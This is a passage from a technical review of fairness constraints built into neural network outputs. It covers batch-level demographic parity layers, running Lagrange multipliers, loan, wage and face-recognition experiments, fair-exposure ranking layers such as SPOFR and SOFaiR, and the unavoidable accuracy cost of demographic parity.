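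The objection is weak for a single limit on group means, because the layer blocks only one of the 2,000 directions in which the outputs for a batch of 2,000 people can move. Bounds on individual predictions are a more serious problem, because a person's raw output gets no gradient when the layer holds their prediction at its lower bound.

### Parity in each batch and parity overall

The layer guarantees its condition for each batch it processes, but an auditor will probably look at all the bank's applicants together. Suppose the bank processes two batches of 100. The first has 80 people from group A and 20 from group B, and both groups have a mean score of 0.7. The second has 20 from group A and 80 from group B, and both means are 0.3. The gap between the group means is zero in each batch, but over both batches group A's mean is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 and group B's is 0.38, a gap of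 0.24.

Troxell and colleagues prove a limit on this effect:

pooled gap ≤ ε + Δ × R × (1/p + 1/(1 − p))

Here p is group A's share of all applicants, Δ is the largest difference between that share and its share of any one batch, and R is the largest absolute group mean in any batch. In the example, p is 0.5, Δ is 0.3 and R is 0.7, so the limit is 0.84, far above the true gap. The bank can get a better limit by first subtracting 0.5 from every score. This doesn't change any gap, but it lowers R to 0.2 and the limit to 0.24, which equals the true gap. If group A's share of a batch never differed from its overall share by more than two percentage points, the limit after the same subtraction would be 0.016.

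If every batch has the same mix of groups, Δ is zero and parity in each batch implies parity overall. A developer can arrange this during training with stratified sampling, which fills each batch with fixed numbers from each group. The *Training Models* guide of fairness_training notes that its sampler drops cases that don't fit into a complete batch, but a bank can't drop live applicants.

Small batches cause a second problem even when the mix of groups is perfect. One of the experiments below uses photographs of people in 14 demographic groups, and the layer requires each group's mean logit to match that of everyone else. In a batch with one person from each group, all 14 must get almost the same logit, so the model gives them all the same answer. The ResNet-18 network was right for 59% of people in batches of 14, 70% in batches of 32 and 77% in batches of 256. Always giving the more common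 answer would have been right for about 55%.

### A running multiplier for small batches

For small batches, Troxell and colleagues replace the hard limit with a charge for unfairness that depends on past batches. The weights of the network stay fixed. For each new batch of n people, the algorithm chooses the predictions that minimise

squared distance from the raw outputs + λ × n × gap

and then updates the multiplier:

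λ ← max(0, λ + η × n × (gap − ε))

The step size η shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the batch number. This is the adjustable multiplier from the section on penalties, but here it corrects predictions as they come in.

When the two groups are equally large, the first formula reduces the gap by 2λ, or to zero if the gap is smaller than 2λ. With batches of 10, a raw gap of 0.5 in each, a tolerance of 0.05 and an initial step size of 0.02, the first batch gets no correction because λ starts at zero. Its gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.45, so λ rises to 0.02 × 10 × 0.45 = 0.09. The second batch's gap is then 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32, which raises λ to about 0.13, and the third batch's gap is about 0.24. With the package's default initial step size of 0.5, λ would rise to 2.25 after one batch and remove the gap completely from roughly the next 25 batches.

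Under the theorem for this algorithm, the average of the batch gaps, weighted by batch size, eventually falls to ε or below. The theorem assumes that every batch has some set of predictions within the tolerance, that batch sizes have an upper limit, and that the raw outputs stay within a bounded distance of permitted ones. By the proof, any excess over ε shrinks at least as fast as the number of batches to the power −1/4, a rate at which halving the excess takes 16 times as many batches.

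The *Inference* guide of fairness_training states that the theorem gives no guarantee after any particular number of batches, and suggests resetting the multiplier at the start of each day or session. Each reset returns λ to zero, so the next batch gets its raw outputs, which training did nothing to make fair.

The average gap in the theorem can differ from the pooled gap. In the example with two batches of 100, the average gap is zero and the pooled gap is 0.24. Troxell and colleagues write that the two agree when the mix of groups is stable, but even then the pooled gap can be smaller. For example, if one batch favours group A by 0.2 and another of the same size and mix favours group B by 0.2, the average gap is 0.2 and the pooled gap is zero.

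None of this works for a batch with only one group, and such batches are common. If group B makes up 20% of applicants and the bank takes them eight at a time in random order, about 17% of batches (0.8⁸) have nobody from group B. According to the package's documentation, empty groups can cause the solver to fail, and users should make sure both groups are present. A bank that scores applicants one at a time can't meet this requirement.

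It could instead compute the two shifts on a large past batch and add them to each new applicant's logit. The layer would then add a fixed offset for each group, with the same limited guarantee for new applicants as group-specific thresholds.

Troxell and colleagues also tested whether the multiplier improves accuracy in very small batches. They report modest gains over the hard limit, but their table shows the opposite if its rows follow the rule in their algorithm. On that reading, ResNet-18's accuracy in batches of 14 was 0.594 with the hard limit and 0.576 with the multiplier. The two were equal in batches of 64 or more.

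### Loans and wages

The experiments compare training through the layer with applying the same projection to an ordinary network's predictions after training, and with adding a penalty of fixed weight λ to the loss.

The first dataset has 2,102 loan applications to the US Small Business Administration, and the task is to predict default. The layer kept the mean logits of rural and other businesses within 0.01 of each other, and did the same for new and established businesses. Over 25 random splits of the data, training through the layer gave an AUC 1.46% higher on average than projecting after training. With a penalty of λ = 1,000, the model met the conditions by predicting the same class for every business, and its AUC was about 45% lower. Troxell and colleagues left out a penalty with a tuned weight because they couldn't find a suitable weight. Small increases in λ often made the model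 predict default for all businesses or for none.

The second task is to predict the hourly wages of 1,200 employees, so that a company can find people who are paid less than expected from their records. Five attributes, such as gender and manager status, each divide the staff in two. For each of the ten groups, the mean predicted wage must match the mean true wage to within 0.0001, on a scale from 0 to 1.

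| Method | Conditions met | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Layer during training | 10 of 10 | 0.0834 |
| Projection afterwards | 10 of 10 | 0.0838 |
| Penalty, λ = 100 | 10 of 10 | 0.0933 |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.0938 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 1 of 10 | 0.0924 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | 1 of 10 | 0.0827 |

Only the largest loss weight met all the conditions, and its error was about 12% higher than the layer's. The layer's advantage over projecting afterwards is tiny. Troxell and colleagues prefer the layer partly because projecting afterwards lowered the predicted wages of 319 people by up to 5%. But the layer makes the same kind of adjustment to its own raw outputs, and they don't report how many people that affects.

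These conditions contain the employees' true wages, so the layer needs them as input to produce its predictions. That is reasonable here because the company knows what it pays, but it would make no sense for predicting an unknown wage. Given a batch of one employee, the layer would return that person's true wage to within 0.0001.

A simpler baseline, linear regression, is also missing. If it is fitted by least squares with an intercept and the five attributes among its features, its average error is exactly zero in each of the ten groups on the data it is fitted to, without a layer or a penalty. The models may also have learned little about wages. If the scaled wages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, predicting 0.5 for everyone gives a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.0833.

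### Faces and five architectures

The largest experiments use two sets of face photographs. In CelebA, with over 200,000 images, the task is to tell whether a person is smiling. In FairFace, with over 100,000, it is to tell whether a person is over 30. The layer equalised mean logits across race and gender groups, with a tolerance of 0.001 for CelebA and 0.0001 for FairFace. Troxell and colleagues trained five networks on each dataset, including two transformers (Swin-T and ViT-B/16) and a small convolutional network built from scratch. The table gives accuracy:

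| Network | CelebA, layer | CelebA, projected afterwards | CelebA, penalty | FairFace, layer | FairFace, projected afterwards | FairFace, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.918 | 0.888 | 0.501 | 0.808 | 0.765 | 0.551 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.904 | 0.885 | 0.500 | 0.762 | 0.748 | 0.550 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.906 | 0.876 | 0.501 | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.550 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.915 | 0.893 | 0.501 | 0.762 | 0.739 | 0.551 |
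| Small network | 0.814 | 0.809 | 0.501 | 0.673 | 0.670 | 0.550 |

Training through the layer was more accurate than projecting afterwards in all ten cases, by 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points. In a repeat with tolerances ten times as large, it was more accurate in nine cases and tied in one. It is therefore fairly clear that training through the layer improves accuracy, but not by how much. With the looser tolerances, Swin-T with the layer lost 2.3 points on CelebA and 3.4 on FairFace, although a looser tolerance permits every prediction that a stricter one does and so should not reduce accuracy. Differences between training runs may be as large as many of the gains in the table.

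The penalty models did no better than guessing, probably because the tolerance was so strict. If two groups have identical logit distributions with a standard deviation of 2, and the test set has 10,000 people from each, their sample means will typically differ by about 2 × √(2/10,000) = 0.028 by chance alone. That is 28 times the CelebA tolerance of 0.001. A network that scores people one at a time can't correct for this difference, so it can stay reliably within the tolerance only by giving everyone almost the same logit. The layer adjusts the whole batch together, so it removes the chance difference along with any real one. In the repeat with looser tolerances, the penalty's accuracy on CelebA rose to 0.705 with ResNet-18 and 0.645 with Swin-T, which fits this explanation.

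The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how penalties perform at the tolerances a bank might choose. Troxell and colleagues call these baselines Lagrangian, but λ stays fixed during each training run. They didn't test adjusting λ during training, which made it much easier to find in experiments by Ramirez and colleagues. Adjusted multipliers would probably also fail at a tolerance of 0.001, for the same statistical reason, but they might do well at a looser one.

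The paper also doesn't give the accuracy of the same networks without any constraint. Its results show that training through the layer loses less accuracy than projecting afterwards, but not how much either loses. Only the wage experiment gives a rough idea, since the model trained with a penalty of λ = 0.01 is hardly constrained and its error was just 0.0007 below the layer's. The paper doesn't report how often the networks detected smiles in each group either. It motivates the CelebA task with cameras that work less well for some users, which can still happen when the groups' mean logits are equal.

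### Thirty-two synthetic datasets

The last experiment uses 32 artificial datasets, one for each combination of five properties that take two values each. The properties are the size of the smaller group, the strength of the link between group and outcome, the noise level, whether the relationship is linear, and the bounds on predictions. Each dataset has 40,000 cases and 150 features. The task is to predict a number, and the groups' mean predictions may differ by at most 0.05. The standard deviation of the outcomes is about 1.

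Training through the layer had the lowest test loss on 22 to 27 of the 32 datasets, depending on the batch sizes. The median improvement over the other methods was about 8% with training batches of 2,000 and about 20% with smaller ones. (The main text gives the smaller size as 256, and an appendix gives it as 20.)

Models trained with penalties often missed even this more realistic target. Troxell and colleagues chose the smallest λ that met the tolerance on validation data. With batches of 2,000, the resulting models exceeded the tolerance on 11 datasets. Seven of the gaps were at least 0.35, or seven times the tolerance, and four of those were more than 15 times the tolerance. Chance differences between samples are much smaller, so these results are better evidence against fixed penalty weights than the results on faces.

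With large batches, the layer did worse than its competitors on six to eight datasets, all among the 16 with tight bounds. Those bounds required every prediction to lie between 0 and 3.5. The outcomes had a mean of zero, so many were negative, and no permitted prediction could match those. Troxell and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in such a restricted region, and that projecting afterwards may avoid the problem. The blocked gradients described above are a likely cause. When the layer holds a prediction at zero, the network learns nothing from that case, even if its raw output should be higher. An ordinary network learns from every case, because the projection clips its predictions only after training.

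## Ranking layers that solve for fair exposure

Rescaling and projection layers output scores, but a job site has to show employers a ranked list of candidates, and a candidate's position in the list determines how much attention they get. Singh and Joachims therefore compare groups by their average exposure. They take relevance scores from a separate model and calculate the most useful ranking that gives the groups equal exposure. SPOFR (Smart Predict and Optimize for Fair Ranking) makes this calculation the last layer of the network that predicts the scores. SOFaiR, a later system, makes the layer faster but no longer enforces a hard limit on unfairness.

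### A lottery over rankings

Suppose a search finds two candidates, Ana from group A and Ben from group B. The first position has an exposure of 1/2, meaning half of employers look at it, and the second has an exposure of 1/3. Either order gives one candidate more exposure than the other. But if the site puts Ana first in half of its searches and Ben first in the other half, each has an expected exposure of 5/12.

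Longer lists rarely have an exactly fair order either. If four positions have exposures of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 and two groups have two candidates each, the most even order puts one group first and fourth. That group's average exposure is 0.35, and the other's is 0.29.

A lottery over several rankings can close this gap. However, 20 candidates have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, far too many to assign a probability to each. The site can instead choose the probability that each candidate lands in each position, as in this table for three candidates:

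| Candidate | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each row sums to 1 because every candidate gets a position, and each column sums to 1 because every position gets a candidate. A table of non-negative numbers with these sums is called a doubly stochastic matrix. A candidate's expected exposure depends only on their row, so the site can work out a fair table without listing any orders.

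To show results, the site must turn the table back into a lottery over orders. It looks for an order that uses only positive entries, such as X, Y, Z, and gives that order a probability equal to the smallest entry used, here 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 from those three entries leaves only the entries of 0.4, which form the order Y, Z, X. The site shows X, Y, Z in 60% of searches and Y, Z, X in the other 40%. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that every doubly stochastic matrix can be split into orders this way, and a table for n candidates needs at most (n − 1)² + 1 of them. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the random draw to the user's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the same order.

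### The linear program

Singh and Joachims choose the table that maximises

sum over candidates i and positions j of uᵢ × Pᵢⱼ × wⱼ

Here uᵢ is candidate i's relevance, the probability that an employer finds them suitable, and Pᵢⱼ is the probability that candidate i lands in position j. The discount wⱼ is the value of showing a relevant candidate in position j, usually 1/log₂(1 + j), which gives 1, 0.631 and 0.5 for the first three positions. The sum is the expected discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of how useful a ranking is. The rows and columns of P must each sum to 1, every entry must lie between 0 and 1, and the groups must have equal average exposure.

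The objective and all the constraints are linear in the unknown probabilities, so this is a linear program that standard solvers can solve exactly. For Ana and Ben, the only unknown is how often Ana comes first. In the table below, Ana's relevance is 1 and Ben's takes two different values. The middle row uses a tolerance δ of 0.05, which is the most that each group's average exposure may differ from the average over all candidates.

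| Rule | Ana first | Exposure, Ana and Ben | DCG if Ben's relevance is 0.9 | DCG if Ben's relevance is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 100% | 0.500 and 0.333 | 1.568 | 1.063 |
| Tolerance of 0.05 | 80% | 0.467 and 0.367 | 1.560 | 0.997 |
| Equal exposure | 50% | 0.417 and 0.417 | 1.549 | 0.897 |

Equal exposure lowers DCG by about 1.2% if Ben is nearly as relevant as Ana, and by 15.6% if he is mostly irrelevant. The lottery is the same in both cases because the constraint ignores relevance. The tolerance reduces the losses to 0.5% and 6.2%, but it also permits an exposure gap of up to 0.10 between the two candidates, since each may be 0.05 from the average.

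In an example from the original paper, three men are slightly more relevant than three women. Sorting by relevance gives the men an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39, which is 45% less, although their average relevance differs by only 0.03. (The paper gives 30%, which seems to be the absolute difference.) An even lottery between two alternating orders, one starting with a man and the other with a woman, equalizes exposure and lowers DCG from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or by 0.4%. If the women's relevance were only 0.01 to 0.03, the same lottery would lower DCG by about 21%.

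*Signed Exposure* (2026) found similarly small losses in a related problem, in which a platform allocates attention that can harm as well as benefit the people who receive it. When the groups overlapped substantially, equal exposure reduced the benefit by 0.2% to 2.3%. But equal exposure generally doesn't give the groups equal shares of the harm.

Singh and Joachims also consider making each group's exposure proportional to its average relevance. If Ben's relevance is 0.9, Ana comes first 63% of the time. If Ben's relevance is 0.1, the program has no solution. Ana would need ten times Ben's exposure, but the first position has only 1.5 times the exposure of the second. Singh and Joachims note that adding candidates from neither group can make such a constraint achievable.

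These ranking layers assume that the site knows the true relevances. In practice the site has to estimate them, and some estimation errors affect the final ranking much more than others.

### Training through the program

In SPOFR, which Kotary, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems*, introduced, a network learns relevance scores with the linear program in place. For each search, the system takes these steps:

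1. The network scores each item separately from its features.
2. A solver puts these scores into the linear program and finds the best table that keeps every group within δ of the average exposure.
3. During training, the loss compares this table with the best fair table for the true relevances.
4. After training, the site breaks the table down into orders and draws one at random.

The loss in step 3, called regret, is the DCG of the best fair lottery minus the DCG of the layer's lottery, both calculated from the true relevances. Suppose the true relevances are 1 for Ana and 0.9 for Ben, and δ is 0.05. If the network predicts 0.7 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben, the layer puts Ben first 80% of the time. The best fair lottery puts Ana first 80% of the time, so the regret is 0.022. If the network instead predicts 0.8 for Ana and 0.7 for Ben, both predictions are 0.2 too low, but the layer still produces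 the best fair lottery, so the regret is zero.

Regret gives training no useful gradient. As Ana's predicted score rises from 0.7, nothing changes until it passes Ben's, and then the lottery jumps. A projection layer doesn't have this problem, because the squared distance it minimises makes its output move gradually with its input. Kotary and colleagues replace regret with SPO+, a convex upper bound on it from earlier work in operations research. If y stands for the true relevances and ŷ for the predicted ones, the gradient with respect to the program's objective is, up to a constant factor,

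best table for (2ŷ − y) − best table for y

With predictions of 0.7 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben, the first table uses scores of 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 and 2 × 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.7. It therefore puts Ana first 20% of the time, while the second table puts her first 80% of the time. Multiplying the difference between the tables by the position discounts gives slopes of −0.22 for Ana's score and +0.22 for Ben's, so gradient descent raises Ana's score and lowers Ben's. Ordinary backpropagation then adjusts the network's weights.

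SPO+ also requires a margin. If the network predicts 0.80 for Ana and 0.79 for Ben, the order is right and the regret is zero. But doubling each prediction and subtracting the true score gives 0.60 for Ana and 0.68 for Ben, so the gradient still pushes the two predictions apart. The gradient vanishes only when Ana's predicted lead exceeds half of her true lead.

Predicting the true relevances gives zero regret under any fairness constraint, so the network doesn't have to learn anything about the groups. Because the layer enforces the constraint, a developer could in principle change δ after training and still meet the new limit, although Kotary and colleagues trained a separate model for each δ.

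Real sites seldom have true relevance scores, so they learn from clicks. Users are less likely to look at items near the bottom of a ranking, so clicks understate those items' relevance. SPOFR corrects for this by dividing each click by the probability that the user looked at that position, so a click in a position that a third of users look at counts as three clicks.

### Tests against loss penalties

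Kotary and colleagues compared SPOFR with two methods that add a weighted unfairness penalty to the training loss. FULTR draws random rankings from the network's scores and penalises the gap in exposure between groups. DELTR penalises only the gap between groups in the probability of being ranked first.

The first dataset, German Credit, describes 1,000 loan applicants, split by loan purpose into two groups in a ratio of about 8 to 2. The second, Microsoft Learning to Rank (MSLR), has web pages that human judges rated for relevance to Bing searches, grouped by a page-quality score. Every list had 20 items. The training sets had 100,000 examples with simulated clicks for German Credit and 120,000 for MSLR. The test sets had 1,500 searches with known relevances for German Credit and 4,000 for MSLR.

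With FULTR and DELTR, raising the penalty weight λ often failed to reduce unfairness across three random seeds per setting, and utility was just as erratic. This fits the general argument that λ has no fixed relation to the fairness gap. With SPOFR, DCG rose steadily as δ increased and came very close to the highest achievable value. SPOFR's average violation was well below δ because δ limits the violation on the worst search.

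SPOFR met its limit in every test search, but neither penalty method did at any setting. Kotary and colleagues therefore compared the methods at lower standards too, such as meeting the limit in a given percentage of searches, and SPOFR still had higher DCG. They attribute the penalty methods' failures partly to exposure gaps in different searches cancelling each other out.

Exposures in a list of 20 are small, so even a tolerance δ that looks strict may not constrain the ranking. If the groups have 8 and 12 items, the most lopsided order puts a group only 0.096 from the average, so a δ of 0.1 would permit every ranking. The experiments used values up to 0.4, but only the lower part of that range constrained typical lists.

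The last experiment divided the MSLR pages into two to seven groups by quality score. DCG fell as the number of groups grew, but the curves converged once δ was loose enough, so the drop probably came from the extra constraints rather than worse predictions. With several groups, FULTR adds up the gaps between all pairs, whereas SPOFR constrains each group separately.

These results show SPOFR controls unfairness much better than the two penalties. They don't show how much training through the layer contributes, because Kotary and colleagues didn't test the alternative of training a network to predict relevance and then solving the same linear program. That method would give the same guarantee in every search. The researchers also suspect their benchmarks were too easy, since SPOFR came so close to the maximum.

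Solving a program for every training example takes time, but SPOFR also needs fewer passes through the data. The table gives approximate total training times on German Credit, calculated from the reported time per pass and number of passes:

| Training examples | SPOFR | SPOFR with stored solutions | FULTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,125 s | 195 s | 145 s |
| 50,000 | 2,201 s | 202 s | 504 s |
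| 100,000 | 4,338 s | 398 s | 1,080 s |

The faster version starts each calculation from the solution to an earlier search with the same mix of groups. With two groups, 20 items can have about a million patterns of group labels, but sorting the items by group first reduces these to about 20, few enough to keep a solver in memory for each. With this change, SPOFR trained faster than FULTR on the two larger datasets.

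### SOFaiR and ordered weighted averages

The linear program has n² unknowns, so a list of 100 items has 25 times as many as a list of 20. SOFaiR, which Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto (2024), in *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages*, proposed to speed up the layer, drops the limit δ and instead maximises

(1 − λ) × DCG + λ × ordered weighted average of the groups' exposures

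An ordered weighted average gives the largest weight to the group with the least exposure, the next largest to the group above it, and so on. With two groups and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, exposures of 0.6 and 0.9 have an ordered weighted average of 0.70, and equal exposures of 0.75 have one of 0.75. (The paper's formula for the weights makes them rise where its own definition requires them to fall, presumably because of a misprint.)

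Without a hard limit on exposure, the layer can build its lottery by sorting, using a version of the Frank–Wolfe method, which reduces a difficult optimization to a series of easy ones. It starts with the items sorted by predicted relevance. At each step, it scores every item by its weighted relevance plus a bonus if the item's group is underexposed. It then sorts the items by this score and mixes the new order into the lottery, with a share of 2/(k + 2) at step k. The existing lottery keeps the rest.

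Take Ana and Ben with relevances of 1 and 0.9 and λ = 0.5. SOFaiR uses the same numbers for exposure as for the discounts, so the two positions now have exposures of 1 and 0.631. Ana starts in first place, so Ben has less exposure and gets the larger weight:

Ana: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.67

Ben: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.78

The layer adds an order with Ben first, at a share of 2/3, so Ana now leads only a third of the time. At the next step she is the one with less exposure, and an order with her in first place brings her share up to 2/3. It then goes to 0.40, 0.60 and 0.43, closing in on one half. After 100 steps, the number that Dinh and colleagues use in training, it is 0.505, and after the 500 they use in testing it is 0.501. (The real algorithm also smooths the switch between the two weights, which the example leaves out.)

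Each step needs only a sort, which takes time proportional to n log n. The orders and their shares already form a lottery, so the site doesn't need to break down a table afterwards. For training, Dinh and colleagues again use the SPO+ gradient. One of the two solutions it requires depends only on the true relevances, so they calculate it once in advance.

### What the weight inside the layer gives up

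With λ = 0.5, the layer gives Ana and Ben equal exposure if their relevances are 1 and 0.9. If Ben's relevance is 0.1, it always ranks Ana first, which creates the largest possible gap in exposure. The exact solution switches between these two outcomes when the difference in relevance passes 1/3. A developer can't guarantee any particular tolerance by choosing λ, because the same λ gives parity in one search and no protection in another.

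The layer also skips the linear program's compromise, which gave Ana an 80% share under a tolerance of 0.05. That share is optimal for SOFaiR only at the exact λ where all shares from 50% to 100% tie. Longer lists have more intermediate solutions, but they still have the limitation that affects weighted sums in training losses. Here it is easier to fix, because the output is already a lottery. Ana would get her 80% share if 60% of searches used the solution that always puts her first and the other 40% used the equal one. A developer could search for λ and the mixture separately for each query without retraining, although this would use up some of the time that SOFaiR saves.

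A weight inside the layer is still better than one in the loss. The layer balances exposure against relevance within every search, so exposure gaps in different searches can't cancel each other out.

Setting λ = 1 doesn't always minimise the disparity between groups of unequal size, although Dinh and colleagues write that it does. Suppose Ben is the only member of group B and three candidates belong to group A, with exposures of 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431 for the four positions. Equal exposure would give everyone 0.64, so the ordered weighted average would also be 0.64. If Ben always comes first, his group has an exposure of 1 and the other averages 0.52. With a weight of 2/3 on the lower group average and 1/3 on the higher, the ordered weighted average rises to 2/3 × 0.52 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.68, so the layer would put Ben first every time. With these weights, the layer can give the smaller group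 more than equal exposure whenever the other group is more than twice as large, because a small drop in the large group's average allows a larger rise in the small group's.

### SOFaiR's running times and violations

Dinh and colleagues tested SOFaiR on MSLR lists of 20 to 100 items and on lists of 20 and 40 items from a similar Yahoo dataset. They used 10,000 MSLR searches for training and 1,000 for testing, and split the items into two groups at the median of one feature. SPOFR's training time rose steeply with list length while SOFaiR's rose only moderately, and on the longest lists SOFaiR trained more than ten times faster. The comparison probably understates SOFaiR's advantage, because SOFaiR ran in Python and SPOFR used a highly optimised solver.

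Both layers had much smaller average violations than FULTR and DELTR, whose violations stayed high on most datasets regardless of λ. The two layers had similar DCG. SOFaiR's was lower than SPOFR's by about 0.05 on lists of 40 and 0.1 on lists of 60, and higher by about 0.1 on lists of 80 and 100. A companion paper by the same three researchers, *End-to-End Learning for Fair Multiobjective Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2024), reports that SOFaiR's violations were an order of magnitude below those of the penalty methods. It also reports a small range in which the penalties were better on both fairness and utility, so a site that tolerates fairly large gaps may not need a layer.

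With three to seven groups, raising λ reduced violations up to a point, after which it only lowered DCG. Overshooting in lists with uneven groups may be one reason. Dinh and colleagues couldn't compare these results with SPOFR because its program had no solution at most of the tolerances they tried. Those failures are hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments on up to seven groups. The constraints themselves can't be the cause, because a completely random order gives every item the same expected exposure and so meets any tolerance for any number of groups. The failures must come from the implementation or the data. For example, a group with no items in a list has no average exposure, and if pages were assigned at random to seven equal groups, about 30% of 20-item lists would be missing at least one group.

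### Longer lists

A search may match thousands of items, but users look at only a few. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) shrinks the linear program's table of unknowns to one row per item and one column for each of the top k positions. With 1,000 items and 10 positions, the table has 10,000 unknowns instead of a million. The paper shows how to extend the table to a full doubly stochastic matrix, which the site can still break down into rankings.

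Breaking a solution down into a lottery over rankings can itself be slow. *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* (2024) reports that the standard method takes time roughly proportional to n⁵ for n items and produces up to (n − 1)² + 1 rankings, or 9,802 for a list of 100. The paper instead uses the expohedron, the set of all exposures that some lottery can achieve. Any point in this set needs at most n rankings, which can be found in time proportional to n² log n.

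With only a few groups, the number of rankings needed is far below the worst case. A linear program with one binding fairness constraint has an optimal solution that mixes at most two rankings, and each additional binding constraint adds at most one more. Solvers that use the simplex method return such a solution. With two groups, SPOFR therefore needs to draw from at most two rankings, however long the list is.

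*Learning to Re-rank with Constrained Meta-Optimal Transport* (Hoyos-Idrobo, 2023) trains one network to predict the fair tables directly, instead of solving a program for each search. In tests on two collections of search queries, the speedup was proportional to the average number of documents per query, with similar fairness and usefulness. To draw a ranking, the site adds random noise to the table and finds the best matching of items to positions, so it doesn't have to store thousands of orders. But both the table and the draws are approximate, so the method no longer guarantees fair exposure for each search.

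*Fast solution to the fair ranking problem using the Sinkhorn algorithm* (Uehara, Ikeda and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger gain, with a method that ran about 1,000 times faster on a graphics processor than a commercial solver. The method uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a table until they have the right sums, and which suits graphics processors well. However, the method maximises the product of all items' expected impact, such as clicks or sales, and places no limit on the gap between groups.

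### Fairness in the loss again

Most ranking methods from 2025 and 2026 have put fairness back into training, where long lists are less of a problem. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that fills one position at a time, choosing among the remaining items with softmax probabilities. If such a model scores Ana 1.39 above Ben, it ranks her above him 80% of the time, but it has no constraint that keeps the difference at 1.39. The method estimates exposure by sampling rankings and averaging, across the samples, each item's probability of being chosen next at each position. The estimate has a usable gradient, so a developer can write almost any fairness loss in a few lines of code.

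Their lists averaged 125 documents on MSLR and 103 on a second dataset, and the model ranked the top 10. Subtracting an estimate of the expected reward during training, a standard way to reduce noise, greatly improved every sampling method they tried it on. FULTR also learns from sampled rankings, so its 2021 results may understate what a loss-based method can now achieve. Oosterhuis and colleagues didn't test their method against SPOFR or SOFaiR, and their fairness losses compare individual documents instead of groups.

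*Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) uses a loss that penalises differences in exposure only among the items that reach the top K positions, since users see those. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) builds a doubly stochastic matrix from a chain of soft swaps, each of which exchanges two items with some probability. This matrix is always a valid table of position probabilities, as in SPOFR, but the method encourages fairness only through its loss.

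*Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) adjusts a multiplier during training until the average exposure gap between two groups falls below a stated limit. The finished model can then rank without solving an optimization problem. But the limit applies only to the average gap, and the method trains to a stricter limit than the one used to report results, to allow for noise between batches.

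*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) keeps the linear program but sets a minimum for each group's average exposure across users. The program can then match each user's preferences more closely. A group can also get very little exposure to some users if it gets enough to others.

*Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) studies ranking policies that have no access to group labels at prediction time, which rules out both SPOFR and SOFaiR.

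## When an output constraint preserves accuracy

The same fairness condition can reduce accuracy a lot or hardly at all. Equal exposure for Ana and Ben, for instance, reduced it far more when Ben was mostly irrelevant than when he was nearly as relevant as Ana. No method could have avoided those losses, because the linear program found the best fair lottery. Poor model scores, or a layer that corrects good scores badly, cause further losses. To know whether a different method would help, a developer has to separate these further losses from the unavoidable ones.

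### Three parts of the loss

Suppose a bank must approve groups A and B at the same rate. Four error rates matter:

| Rule | Error |
|---|---|
| Best possible rule without the constraint | 15% |
| Best possible rule that meets the constraint | 17% |
| Best rule that meets the constraint using only the model's scores and the group | 20% |
| The rule the bank deploys | 21% |

The constraint accounts for the increase from 15% to 17%. Error in the learned scores adds the next 3 points, and the method that turns scores into decisions adds the last point. Xian and colleagues analyse all three increases for demographic parity.

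A before-and-after comparison doesn't separate these parts. If the bank's unconstrained model has an error of 18%, the constraint seems to add 3 percentage points of error. But that model's error was already 3 points higher than that of the best possible rule, so some of the loss from poor scores existed before the constraint.

The accuracy loss that fairness itself requires depends on the applicants and on what the features reveal about them, so no training method can reduce it. More data or a better model reduces the loss from errors in the scores. The loss from the method depends on how well the correction or the training works. For rescaled graph scores, for example, Krasanakis and Papadopoulos derived a distance from the original scores within which training can, in theory, reach the best fair scores. Training through the output layer can reduce both the loss from score errors and the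 loss from the method, because it changes the scores themselves.

### Base rates of 0.6 and 0.4

A group's base rate is the share of its members who repay. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under demographic parity the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

Let b_A and b_B be the base rates and r the approval rate that both groups share. If the bank made no errors in a group, its approval rate there would equal the base rate. Each error moves the number of approvals away from the number of repayers by at most one, so

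error in A ≥ |b_A − r|

error in B ≥ |b_B − r|

The distances from r to the two base rates add up to at least the distance between the base rates, which gives

error in A + error in B ≥ |b_A − b_B|

With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the errors add up to at least 0.2, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.1 or more. This holds for every model, whether the bank uses a layer, a penalty or thresholds. Even a bank that knew exactly who would repay could do no better than this:

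| Shared approval rate | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error, equal groups | Overall error, 80% in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Zhao and Gordon point out that their bound does not depend on group sizes, so overall error can be small even when the error for a minority group is large. In the first row, a bank with 80% of its applicants in group A has an overall error of 4%, but it is wrong about one in five people in group B.

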